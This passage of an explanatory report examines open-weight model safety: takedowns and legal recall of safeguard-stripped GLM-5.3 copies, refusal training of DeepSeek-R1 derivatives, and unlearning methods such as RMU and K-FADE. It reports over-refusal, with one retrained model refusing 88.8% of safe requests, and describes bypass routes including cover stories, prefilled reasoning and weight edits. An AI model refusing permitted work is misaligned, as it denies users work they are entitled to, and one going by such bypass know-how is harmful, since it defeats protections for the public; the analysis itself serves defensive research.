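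The count of 6,500 is a rough guide to the danger. It misses stripped models that their uploaders didn't tag, and it probably includes many compressed copies of the same few models and many models too small or too old to be much use to an attacker. Hugging Face already hosted over 2 million models in 2025, so the tagged ones are well under 1% of the total. A better measure would be the number of distinct models on the list that come from a base as capable as GLM-5.3, because an attacker needs to find only one.

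Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Because the policy depends on what a model is designed for, the easiest models to catch are those whose uploaders openly state a prohibited purpose. An uploader can delete the word "offensive" from the description and post the same weights again. A host can block an exact re-upload by comparing file fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, but compressing the model differently or changing a single weight produces a new fingerprint. Recognising a modified copy takes more work, such as comparing the weights themselves.

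Taking down copies of GLM-5.3 that have been stripped of their safeguards can protect people only as far as the official version's own safeguards do, and Hugging Face still offers the official version. Irregular's tests showed that the official version hardly needs stripping to be used for attacks on software. Removing the stripped copies may make some difference for other kinds of harm, since in a separate set of Anthropic's tests the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were gone.

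### What the law can order

Meta's notices to GitHub relied on copyright. A US host that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from being sued over it, so hosts tend to comply quickly. But copyright works much better against leaks than against deliberate releases. A company that has published a model under a permissive licence has already allowed everyone to copy it, so it can't later claim that the copies are infringing. It is also doubtful whether copyright covers weights at all, since a training process, not a person, sets the numbers.

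Some licences allow a limited form of recall. Meta can end its Llama 3 licence with anyone who breaches it, and that person must then immediately delete the model and everything derived from it, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses terms of service. The clause applies only when a user breaches the licence, so discovering that the model is dangerous would not trigger it. Meta would also have to find out who the user is. A legal threat can work well against an identifiable publisher, but is less likely to deter an anonymous uploader in another country. Techyon, summarising a forum post, reports that one project that publishes models without safeguards withdrew all its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf.

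The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of this. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable made such fines possible from August 2026.

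The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for models, so readers have to adapt the definitions. Withdrawal means stopping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. This is feasible for an open-weight model, since the developer can delete its own pages, stop its hosted service and ask other sites to follow. Recall means getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. That makes sense for a physical product, but nobody who returns a file can prove that no copy remains, and the developer of an open-weight model built no switch for disabling it. In practice, a recall could only be a public notice asking holders to delete the model or move to a repaired version, perhaps with a direct message to any business customers the developer knows about.

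Article 93 requests also go only to a model's provider, which excludes people who merely hold the weights and usually those who strip safeguards. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. National authorities have a separate power to make companies withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk. This would cover a bank or hospital supplier that had built a dangerous model into a product, but those organisations would mostly obey a notice anyway. A European recall of GLM-5.3 could therefore stop a good deal of legitimate use while barely affecting attackers. It would also be difficult to fine a company in Beijing.

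A law could instead forbid people to possess a model. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. This would let police charge people when they find such a tool on a seized computer, and it may frighten some people into deleting theirs. The ban works because tools made for that purpose have no innocent uses, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 and GLM-5.3 have millions between them, so a ban on possessing either would make criminals of students and hobbyists.

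### Whether takedowns are worth the trouble

In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, argues for withdrawing copies. He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model of its safeguards themselves, but he objects to offering a stripped model to everyone on the best-known site in the field, because that also serves people who would never have managed to strip one. A popular download page may add thousands of dangerous users, compared with one when a skilled group keeps its model private. Casper and colleagues likewise write that ceasing to serve a model can make it much less accessible, even though existing copies keep circulating. This argument is reasonable, since small obstacles do seem to put off many casual users, and it doesn't depend on removing every copy.

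Defenders of models without refusals point out that they have honest uses. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the foundations for the technique, said he felt torn. Hugging Face had reason to sympathise with the defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in because the commercial models refused to help. By the available accounts, though, the investigators used GLM-5.2 itself, with no mention of a stripped version. The episode is therefore a good argument against withdrawing open-weight models altogether, but a much weaker one for hosting a version advertised as a tool for attacks.

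Takedowns can also move models to another host without making them harder to get. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, some of which had been used to make pornography of those people without their consent. It gave uploaders a short period before removal. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models before they were removed, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. The notice was presumably meant as a courtesy to people who might lose their work, but it also gave users time to copy the models. A host that finds a dangerous model would do better to warn the other large hosts, remove the model, and only then explain the removal publicly.

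Legitimate users lose very little when Hugging Face removes a model marketed for attacks, so it might as well do so consistently. Withdrawing a widely used base model is much harder to justify once it has spread, because honest users lose a tool and skilled attackers already have their copies. But in the first few hours, a host can still prevent the spread altogether if it removes the page before anyone has finished downloading the model.

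## Training a released model to refuse

Even when nobody can withdraw the old copies of a model, someone can still publish a better-behaved version alongside them. Refusal training is the way to make one that takes the fewest resources. It changes how the model uses its abilities without removing them. In a single conversation, a model that refuses can look just like one that lacks the ability to answer. But if someone gets past the refusal and the model answers competently, it had the ability all along.

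DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an example of a model that could refuse harmful requests but tended not to. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a train of thought before it answers. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces DeepSeek-R1's response to someone who wanted to hold a large event without the police finding out. The model wrote in its reasoning that this might be illegal and that it should stress legality, but then gave advice on avoiding attention.

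### How trainers add refusals

The simplest method is to show the model examples. Each example pairs a request *x* with the answer *y* that the trainers want, in this case a refusal. The model gives every possible answer some probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average over all the examples of

−log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the wanted answer to that request. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1. The same weights handle every request, so the change spreads to requests that were not among the examples. Nothing in the formula is specific to safety. It is the ordinary formula for fine-tuning, which is why later fine-tuning can undo the work.

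Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another AI model has judged one answer better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model to predict those judgements, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from that model. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate model and adjusts the chatbot to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Comparisons can teach things that are hard to convey with single examples, such as the difference between a curt refusal and one that directs a suicidal user to help.

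A model that sees only refusals in training learns to refuse too much. It may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Trainers therefore mix in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) added 915 such requests to a set of 1,000 harmful ones. Averaged over two models, the share of borderline test questions that the models did not needlessly refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

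### Repairs to DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1 lacked extensive safety training and responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller derivatives with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Several teams outside DeepSeek soon retrained the derivatives to refuse unsafe prompts.

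Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the earliest of these attempts, *SafeChain*. They had the 70-billion-weight derivative answer 50,000 requests, about half of them harmless, five times each. They kept the 40,000 requests for which an automatic checker judged all five answers safe, and trained two smaller derivatives on one answer to each. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers to the same requests from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that does not write out its reasoning.

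Wang and colleagues put the quality of their training examples ahead of the number. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They gave R1 a written safety policy for each request and had it reason from the policy to an answer. GPT-4o scored the results on three criteria, and the researchers kept only those with full marks. They then picked a varied set of 1,000 from these.

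Zhang and colleagues told R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk in its own reasoning, and discarded the answers that didn't refuse. This gave them 15,000 examples, 5,000 of which involved jailbreaks.

All three teams retrained the 8-billion-weight derivative based on Llama:

| Training data | Examples | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Score on 500 maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
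| SafeChain | 40,000 | 46.6% → 62.3% safe | 48.8% → 62.8% safe | 86.6% → 83.2% |
| GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests | 40,000 | 46.6% → 98.1% safe | 48.8% → 97.2% safe | 86.6% → 70.0% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 59.1% → 100% safe | 53.2% → 92.8% safe | 81.0% → 81.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | harm score 0.36 → 0.00 | harm score 0.71 → 0.25 | 91.3% → 91.7% |

The teams used different measurements, so the same model has different starting scores. RealSafe-R1's harm score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

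Training on GPT-3.5's answers made the model very safe but much less capable. Its score on a competitive programming test fell from 40.4% to 17.4%, probably because the short answers trained it not to reason before answering. SafeChain preserved the model's reasoning but added little safety. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* also found that training directly on R1's safe answers does little for safety because they contain risky patterns, and that removing those patterns helps a great deal. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both gave R1 explicit safety instructions before collecting its answers, which is probably why their results were so much better.

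STAR-1 is the most impressive of the three for the amount of computing it used. Across five derivatives, the average safety score rose by 40 percentage points and the average reasoning score fell by 1.1. Training the 8-billion-weight model took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or six GPU hours. The smallest model gained 54.5 points in safety and the 32-billion-weight model gained 27.7, mainly because the larger one started from a higher score.

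Zhang and colleagues write that RealSafe-R1 kept its general ability, which is nearly right. Their 32-billion-weight model's average score rose from 69.7 to 70.3, but only because the average includes a truthfulness test, on which the model gained almost eight points. It lost about one point on average across the other four tests, which cover maths, science and programming.

Its greater drawback was over-refusal. The paper describes a "slight increase" in refusals of safe requests, but the share refused outright rose from 4.8% to 18.8% for the 32-billion-weight model and from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7-billion-weight model. The smaller model also refused 98% of the unsafe requests in the same test, so it had learned to refuse almost anything that looked sensitive. The requests used to create RealSafe-R1's training data were all harmful, with no harmless requests that resembled them. Few people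 would choose a model that refuses so many safe requests when they can download the original.

### The full-size model, and what "safe" included

In the largest repair, Zhejiang University and Huawei retrained the full R1 model and announced the result, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, in September 2025. According to the project's page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, they wrote safety examples in Chinese and English with the reasoning included, trained the model on them, and then applied RLHF. They published the new weights, which need at least eight of Huawei's servers to run. Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports that the training used 1,000 Huawei chips and that DeepSeek had no apparent involvement.

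Huawei announced that the model blocked nearly 100% of common harmful content and lost less than 1% of its performance. Its overall safety score was 83%, which was 8% to 15% better than rivals including the original R1. That is a modest gain for such a large project, although the original R1 may have had less room for improvement than its small derivatives.

"Harmful content" here included politically sensitive topics. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes the model as safe by the Chinese government's standards. Whoever retrains a model decides what it will refuse, and people who disagree with those choices have a reason to keep the original, even if they mean no harm. A retrained model that refuses to help with weapons and also censors political topics will probably reach fewer users outside China than one that only refuses to help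 with weapons.

### Disguised requests

DeepSeek-R1-Safe's success rate dropped from nearly 100% to 40% when testers disguised harmful requests as role play, embedded them in invented scenarios or put them in code. The other projects did better, though how much better depends on the test. STAR-1's 32-billion-weight model gave safe answers to all the plain requests in one set and to 93.6% of the disguised ones in another, but those disguises were fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues used an attack in which a second AI model rewrites the request after each failure. Their own 32-billion-weight model scored 0.00 for harm on plain requests and 0.27 against this attack. The original model had scored 0.73, so the training still removed most of the harm.

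The second test is more like a real attack, since people try again when a request fails. There is particular reason for caution about the high score for GPT-3.5's answers on disguised requests, because the training and test requests came from the same collection.

*Security Stress Test*, a report by FAR.AI on another DeepSeek model, points out that once someone shares a working bypass for a downloadable model, others can use it indefinitely. They don't need to know how to train a model or even why the bypass works.

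### Why refusals come off

As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable features, such as the language of the text. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that the refusal behaviour developers had trained into the chat models they studied depended on one such pattern, which they called a direction. Normally the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the models began to comply, and when they added it, the models refused harmless instructions too.

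Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including some on safety grounds and others where the request was too vague to answer, and finds a distinct direction for each. The different kinds of refusal share a small core, and their other parts mostly affect the style of the refusal. This doesn't make refusals much harder to remove, because the shared core is still easy to target.

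A model trained to refuse keeps the ability to do what it refuses, because that ability lies mostly outside the parts of the model that produce the refusal. Even a model's recognition that a request is harmful seems to be separate from its refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which a jailbreak suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. R1 behaved in much the same way with the event and the police.

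### Losing refusals by accident

People also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers tried to remove the refusals, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless questions and answers also weakened both models' refusals, though less. The paper suggests that the model may partly forget its earlier training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

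Later work has found the same effect with less data and narrower subjects. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which training on just 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that safeguards also weakened substantially after training on school maths problems. Screening the training data for harmful content does not help in these cases because the data contains none.

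One of DeepSeek's derivatives may be a real example of later training weakening a model's safety. DeepSeek built the 70-billion-weight model from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to refuse. Jiang and colleagues compared the two on 350 pairs of answers to harmful requests and found that DeepSeek's reasoning training had made the model less safe. The smaller derivatives are poor evidence for this because DeepSeek built them from base models that had not been trained to refuse.

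Refusals lost this way may be easy to restore. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that steers a model toward refusing, and that this explains both why refusals are fragile and why they can be recovered. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues points in the same direction. When they made the 7-billion-weight derivative skip its reasoning and answer at once, safe answers to plain harmful requests rose from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training. The tendency to refuse was still in the weights, but the reasoning usually led the model past it. (Skipping the reasoning also gives up the main advantage of a reasoning model, so this is not much of a repair.)

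A hospital or school that fine-tunes a repaired model on its own documents may not notice that the model's refusals have weakened, because the model gets better at the intended task and the staff have no reason to ask it anything dangerous. They can test refusals after every round of fine-tuning and repeat the refusal training if needed. At STAR-1's prices, this is a small expense for a small model. Researchers are also trying to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, which is harder.

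### What it cost to strip GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 as released already refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, so more ordinary refusal training could have raised that figure by only a few points. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested three ways of getting past the refusals, making 50 attempts with each in a simulated setting. A cover story about a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning, which the operator of a self-hosted model can do, worked 92% of the time. Editing the weights to remove the refusals worked every time.

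The editing took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. Afterwards, the model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests. Its score on science questions did not fall.

That last result matters because crude tampering can damage a model, and an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but does it badly. A science test does not directly measure skill at building attacks, so the model may have lost some of that skill. But a general loss of ability would very likely have shown up on the test, and the result fits the research on how refusals work.

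Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is not surprising. CAISI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but still warned that people who self-host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. Vonk (2026) notes in *Open weights, no brakes* that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. People who download one of these versions do not have to remove the safeguards themselves.

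Attackers win because whoever holds the weights can always change the model after a defender repairs it, not because removing refusals takes less compute than adding them. Scaling STAR-1's six GPU hours up to a model with 753 billion weights gives something like 560 GPU hours for adding refusals, close to Anthropic's estimate for an experienced team to remove them. This comparison is very rough, since the chips and methods differ. But both jobs take little compute compared with building the model. A defender could probably repeat the repair many times, but that wouldn't stop attackers.

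### What restored refusals still do

Most people who use an open-weight model never edit its weights. They use it through an app or a company's chatbot, often without knowing which model it is. If the company switches to a version trained to refuse harmful requests, its users get that protection without doing anything. A teenager who asks about self-harm may get a helpline referral instead of instructions, and someone who asks on impulse how to poison a neighbour may get a refusal and drop the idea.

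The best evidence for this kind of benefit comes from users' real requests to a chatbot. On one set of harmful requests, retraining the 32-billion-weight derivative on STAR-1 raised its share of safe answers from 80.0% to 91.6%. On a similar set, RealSafe-R1's version refused 67.8% of requests outright, compared with 49.6% before retraining. These gains are smaller than those on the researchers' invented requests, but probably closer to what a company would see. They do not estimate Commey's *δ*, the share of casual misuse that a safeguard deters, because the tests do not record whether the person would have given up or rephrased the question.

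Training a model to refuse helps least against cyberattacks, the danger that made GLM-5.3 notable. STAR-1's safety policies cover eight subjects, including harassment, self-harm, privacy and crime in general, but none is specifically about attacks on software. Trainers could easily add that subject, but they would have trouble choosing the examples. In other areas, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one still differs from it in some way that the model can learn. But a security engineer who wants to confirm that a flaw is serious may type exactly the same words as a criminal who wants to exploit it. Teaching the model to help both would do nothing about cyberattacks, and if trainers teach it to refuse both, defenders will go back to the original version, as Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to help them. A company that runs the model on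 its own servers can at least check who is asking.

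## Removing a capability from an existing model

Refusal training leaves a model able to do what it refuses to do, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use that ability. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or a particular skill and leave everything else intact. If it worked, a jailbreak would give an attacker nothing useful. But a model that gives wrong answers about viruses after unlearning may still have the knowledge in its weights, in a form it no longer uses.

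### Removed or only suppressed

The amount of training needed to restore the capability can distinguish these two cases. A model has lost a capability if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. If restoring it takes much less, the unlearning only suppressed the capability.

Completely removing a capability only makes restoring it as hard as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. That can still be easy, since a model with a good grounding in general biology will learn virology quickly even if it has never read about it.

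*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's answers alone can't establish that a capability has been removed, so the test has to involve retraining. The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean, but it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

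This fits a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which describes fine-tuning as typically adding a minimal "wrapper" on top of capabilities that stay unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from that paper.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe a middle level between suppression and removal, where training weakens the model's internal representation of the knowledge without erasing it. They reserve the term "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. They consider true forgetting necessary for hazardous knowledge, but none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

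### WMDP

Most research on unlearning dangerous knowledge tests models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Researchers usually aim for a score near 25% after unlearning.

Publishing an exam on how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who created WMDP, had experts write questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or lies close to it. One question, for example, is which of several viruses used to carry genes into cells works on both dividing and non-dividing cells. The experts also flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Li and colleagues tested models on these privately and found that a model's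 score was close to its score on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

The 25% expected from random guessing is an unreliable baseline for a model that knows no biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model could presumably do much better than chance without knowing the subject. If a model's score drops to 30% after unlearning, the training may have disrupted how it processes any question on the subject, as well as removing knowledge. For their own tests, O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also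 made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

### RMU, step by step

Li and colleagues published the exam along with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations on dangerous text and normal ones on everything else.

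The method starts with two collections of text. The "forget" set represents what the model should lose. For biology, it contained the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and for hacking, relevant passages from GitHub. The "retain" set represents what the model should keep, and Li and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia articles for it. They had also collected harmless biology and computer science texts, but training on those tended to bring back what the model was supposed to lose.

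Next, RMU makes a frozen copy of the model for reference and picks one fairly early layer to work on. It also picks a random direction, *u*, which is a list of numbers as long as the layer's activations, scaled to have length 1. The direction stays the same throughout. Training then tries to make two quantities small:

*F* = average over forget text of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c u*‖²

*R* = average over retain text of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

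Here *t* is a token, *h*(*t*) is the list of activations that the model in training produces for it at the chosen layer, and *h*₀(*t*) is the list from the frozen copy. The number *c* sets how large the useless activations should be. The double bars with the small 2 mean: subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add them up. *F* is small when every dangerous token produces roughly the same large, meaningless signal, *c u*. *R* is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The full loss is

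*L* = *F* + *αR*

where *α* sets how much weight to put on leaving ordinary text alone.

An invented example with two activations instead of thousands shows how *F* and *R* balance. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 20, so the target is (12, 16). A dangerous token initially produces (3, 1), so *F* is 81 + 225 = 306. After some training it produces (11, 15), and *F* has dropped to 2. Meanwhile an ordinary token has drifted from (2, 4) to (2, 3.5), which makes *R* 0.25. If *α* is 100, that drift adds 25 to the loss, compared with 2 from *F*, so the next adjustments will mostly restore the ordinary token's activations.

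These adjustments change weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Zephyr-7B, one of the models Li and colleagues used, has 32 layers, so 29 of them keep their original weights.

### What RMU does inside the model

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this ruins the model's answers. If every dangerous token produces nearly the same activations, the later layers can't distinguish those tokens, and the model's prediction of the next token hardly depends on the question. The model gives no option a high probability and produces wrong answers or nonsense. The paper also explains why RMU works best in early layers. Activations grow larger in later layers, and training fails to converge once they exceed the target. The researchers fixed this by scaling the target to the size of the activations.

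In a later paper, *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare the random direction to noise that floods the model's internal signal and obscures its access to the knowledge. When they instead steered dangerous text toward a meaningful pattern, one associated with truthfulness, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as far as with noise, and its score on one test of truthfulness rose from 55.0% to 62.3%. RMU therefore seems to disrupt the model's access to the knowledge without removing it.

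Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answers from the internal activations of models treated with an early version of RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the method did more than hide the knowledge superficially. But RMU scrambles activations on purpose, so the probes' failure is weak evidence about what is still in the weights.

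### How well RMU works

RMU cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Results on two larger models were similar. One of them, Yi-34B, dropped from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology and lost two points on MMLU.

The damage was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B kept most of its ability in college biology and college computer science but did much worse in introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this kind of problem to RMU's indiscriminate noise, which also disrupts harmless knowledge that shares parts of the model's internal representation with dangerous knowledge. It proposes disturbing only selected features.

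RMU appears to resist jailbreaks better than refusal training. Li and colleagues ran an automatic search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two dangerous questions, one from each subject. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. A version treated with the early form of RMU was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours. Two questions are a small sample, but the result makes sense because jamming doesn't depend on how someone words the request.

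Someone who has the weights can retrain the model as well as prompt it. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for hosted models, where the provider can apply it just before serving the model. They write that it does not address relearning in open models.

### Raising the loss on unwanted text

An older approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Fine-tuning normally lowers −log *p*, the penalty for giving the training text a low probability *p*. Gradient ascent raises that penalty on the forget set, usually while lowering it on the retain set to limit damage to other capabilities.

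The penalty in gradient ascent has no upper limit. It reaches 13.8 when the model gives the unwanted text a probability of one in a million, and it can keep rising for as long as training continues, which can ruin the model's general abilities. In Li and colleagues' tests, LLMU, a method that builds on gradient ascent, barely lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score, leaving it at 59.5%, but cut the model's conversation score from 7.33 out of 10 to 1.00. Newer versions use penalties that level off. Another method, which Lee and colleagues call MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on unwanted text, so training has a natural stopping point.

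Running training backwards, through gradient ascent, also does not return the weights along their original path. Shankar and colleagues explain that the weights take a new path, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

### K-FADE

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tackle the damage to everything else more directly. Their method, K-FADE, first uses ordinary text to estimate how sensitive the model's normal output is to changes in each weight. It then changes the weights in the way that suppresses the unwanted text most for a given amount of disturbance. Each step is

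new weights = old weights + *η G*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the direction that most quickly makes the unwanted text less likely, *G* is a table of how changes in the weights affect ordinary output, and *η* is the size of the step.

If a model had only two weights, A and B, and changing A suppressed the unwanted text twice as fast as changing B, gradient ascent would move A twice as far. But if ordinary output were eight times as sensitive to A as to B, K-FADE would move B four times as far as A, because it divides each weight's effect on the unwanted text by this sensitivity, giving 2/8 for A and 1/1 for B. The real calculation also covers how weights interact. For a model with 7 billion weights, a full table of sensitivities and interactions would have 49 billion billion entries, so K-FADE approximates it with much smaller tables.

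McKinney and colleagues compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, a method that steers the model toward bland but fluent text on unwanted subjects:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) | Change in output on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 5.3 |
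| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 2.9 |

The last column shows how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's, on average, over 30,000 everyday instructions (measured as 100 times the KL divergence per token). All three methods suppress the WMDP answers about equally well, but K-FADE changes ordinary output only a little over half as much as RMU does.

The researchers read the outputs that had changed most and found some odd side effects that the averages did not show. Models treated with RMU or K-FADE produced gibberish on texts about viruses or hacking, and the K-FADE model also produced it on cell biology and genetics. The ELM model produced less gibberish but became noticeably worse at programming, and sometimes answered a request involving a simple C program with something unrelated. McKinney and colleagues conclude that pushing a model toward random guessing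 on WMDP is a poor measure of unlearning, which is consistent with the longest-answer result.

K-FADE's most practical feature is its reusable update. Subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones gives a file of differences. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own documents and some of the unwanted knowledge comes back, the hospital can add the same differences to the new weights without repeating the calculation. Adding them lowered the biology score even of models that the researchers had deliberately retrained on the forget set, and K-FADE's differences worked better than RMU's or ELM's. A company that hosts many fine-tuned versions of one model could presumably treat them all this way. But this only helps if whoever has the weights wants the knowledge gone. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE is not an effective defence against attackers who hold the weights, because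 fine-tuning can reverse it.

### Retraining on filtered data

The most reliable way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to leave that subject out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and the others on versions with most of the material related to biological threats removed.

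There was too much text to read, so the researchers filtered it automatically. They had a language model collect technical terms indicative of the unwanted subjects from about 24,000 research papers on those subjects. A simple program then searched every document for these terms, and more than 90% of the documents contained too few to need further checking. The researchers could either discard all the remaining documents or pass them to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to identify harmless ones to keep. Discarding them all removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from the shorter final phase. Using the classifier reduced the final-phase figure to 5.0%.

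The filtered models scored no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to rate each answer separately. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations much as RMU does. The higher score may not reflect more biology knowledge, because a model without that knowledge can still use test-taking shortcuts, while a model with scrambled activations may not be able to. The filtered models were also far more resistant to fine-tuning than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training.

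O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability. Their exams covered school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics, which overlap too much with the filtered material. The filtered model is probably noticeably worse at virology.

The researchers tried to leave the model misinformed as well as ignorant. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with false information and added these fake papers to the training text. This failed, and in many cases the model's score on the threat questions went up. The researchers suspect that the fake papers still taught it enough about the style of biology to help it guess.

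A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models a paper's abstract before a question about it, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model's help, but the model may still be useful for explaining the document or combining it with others. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

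### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Retraining on filtered data requires someone to screen the whole training set. Lee and colleagues found a way to avoid this with distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

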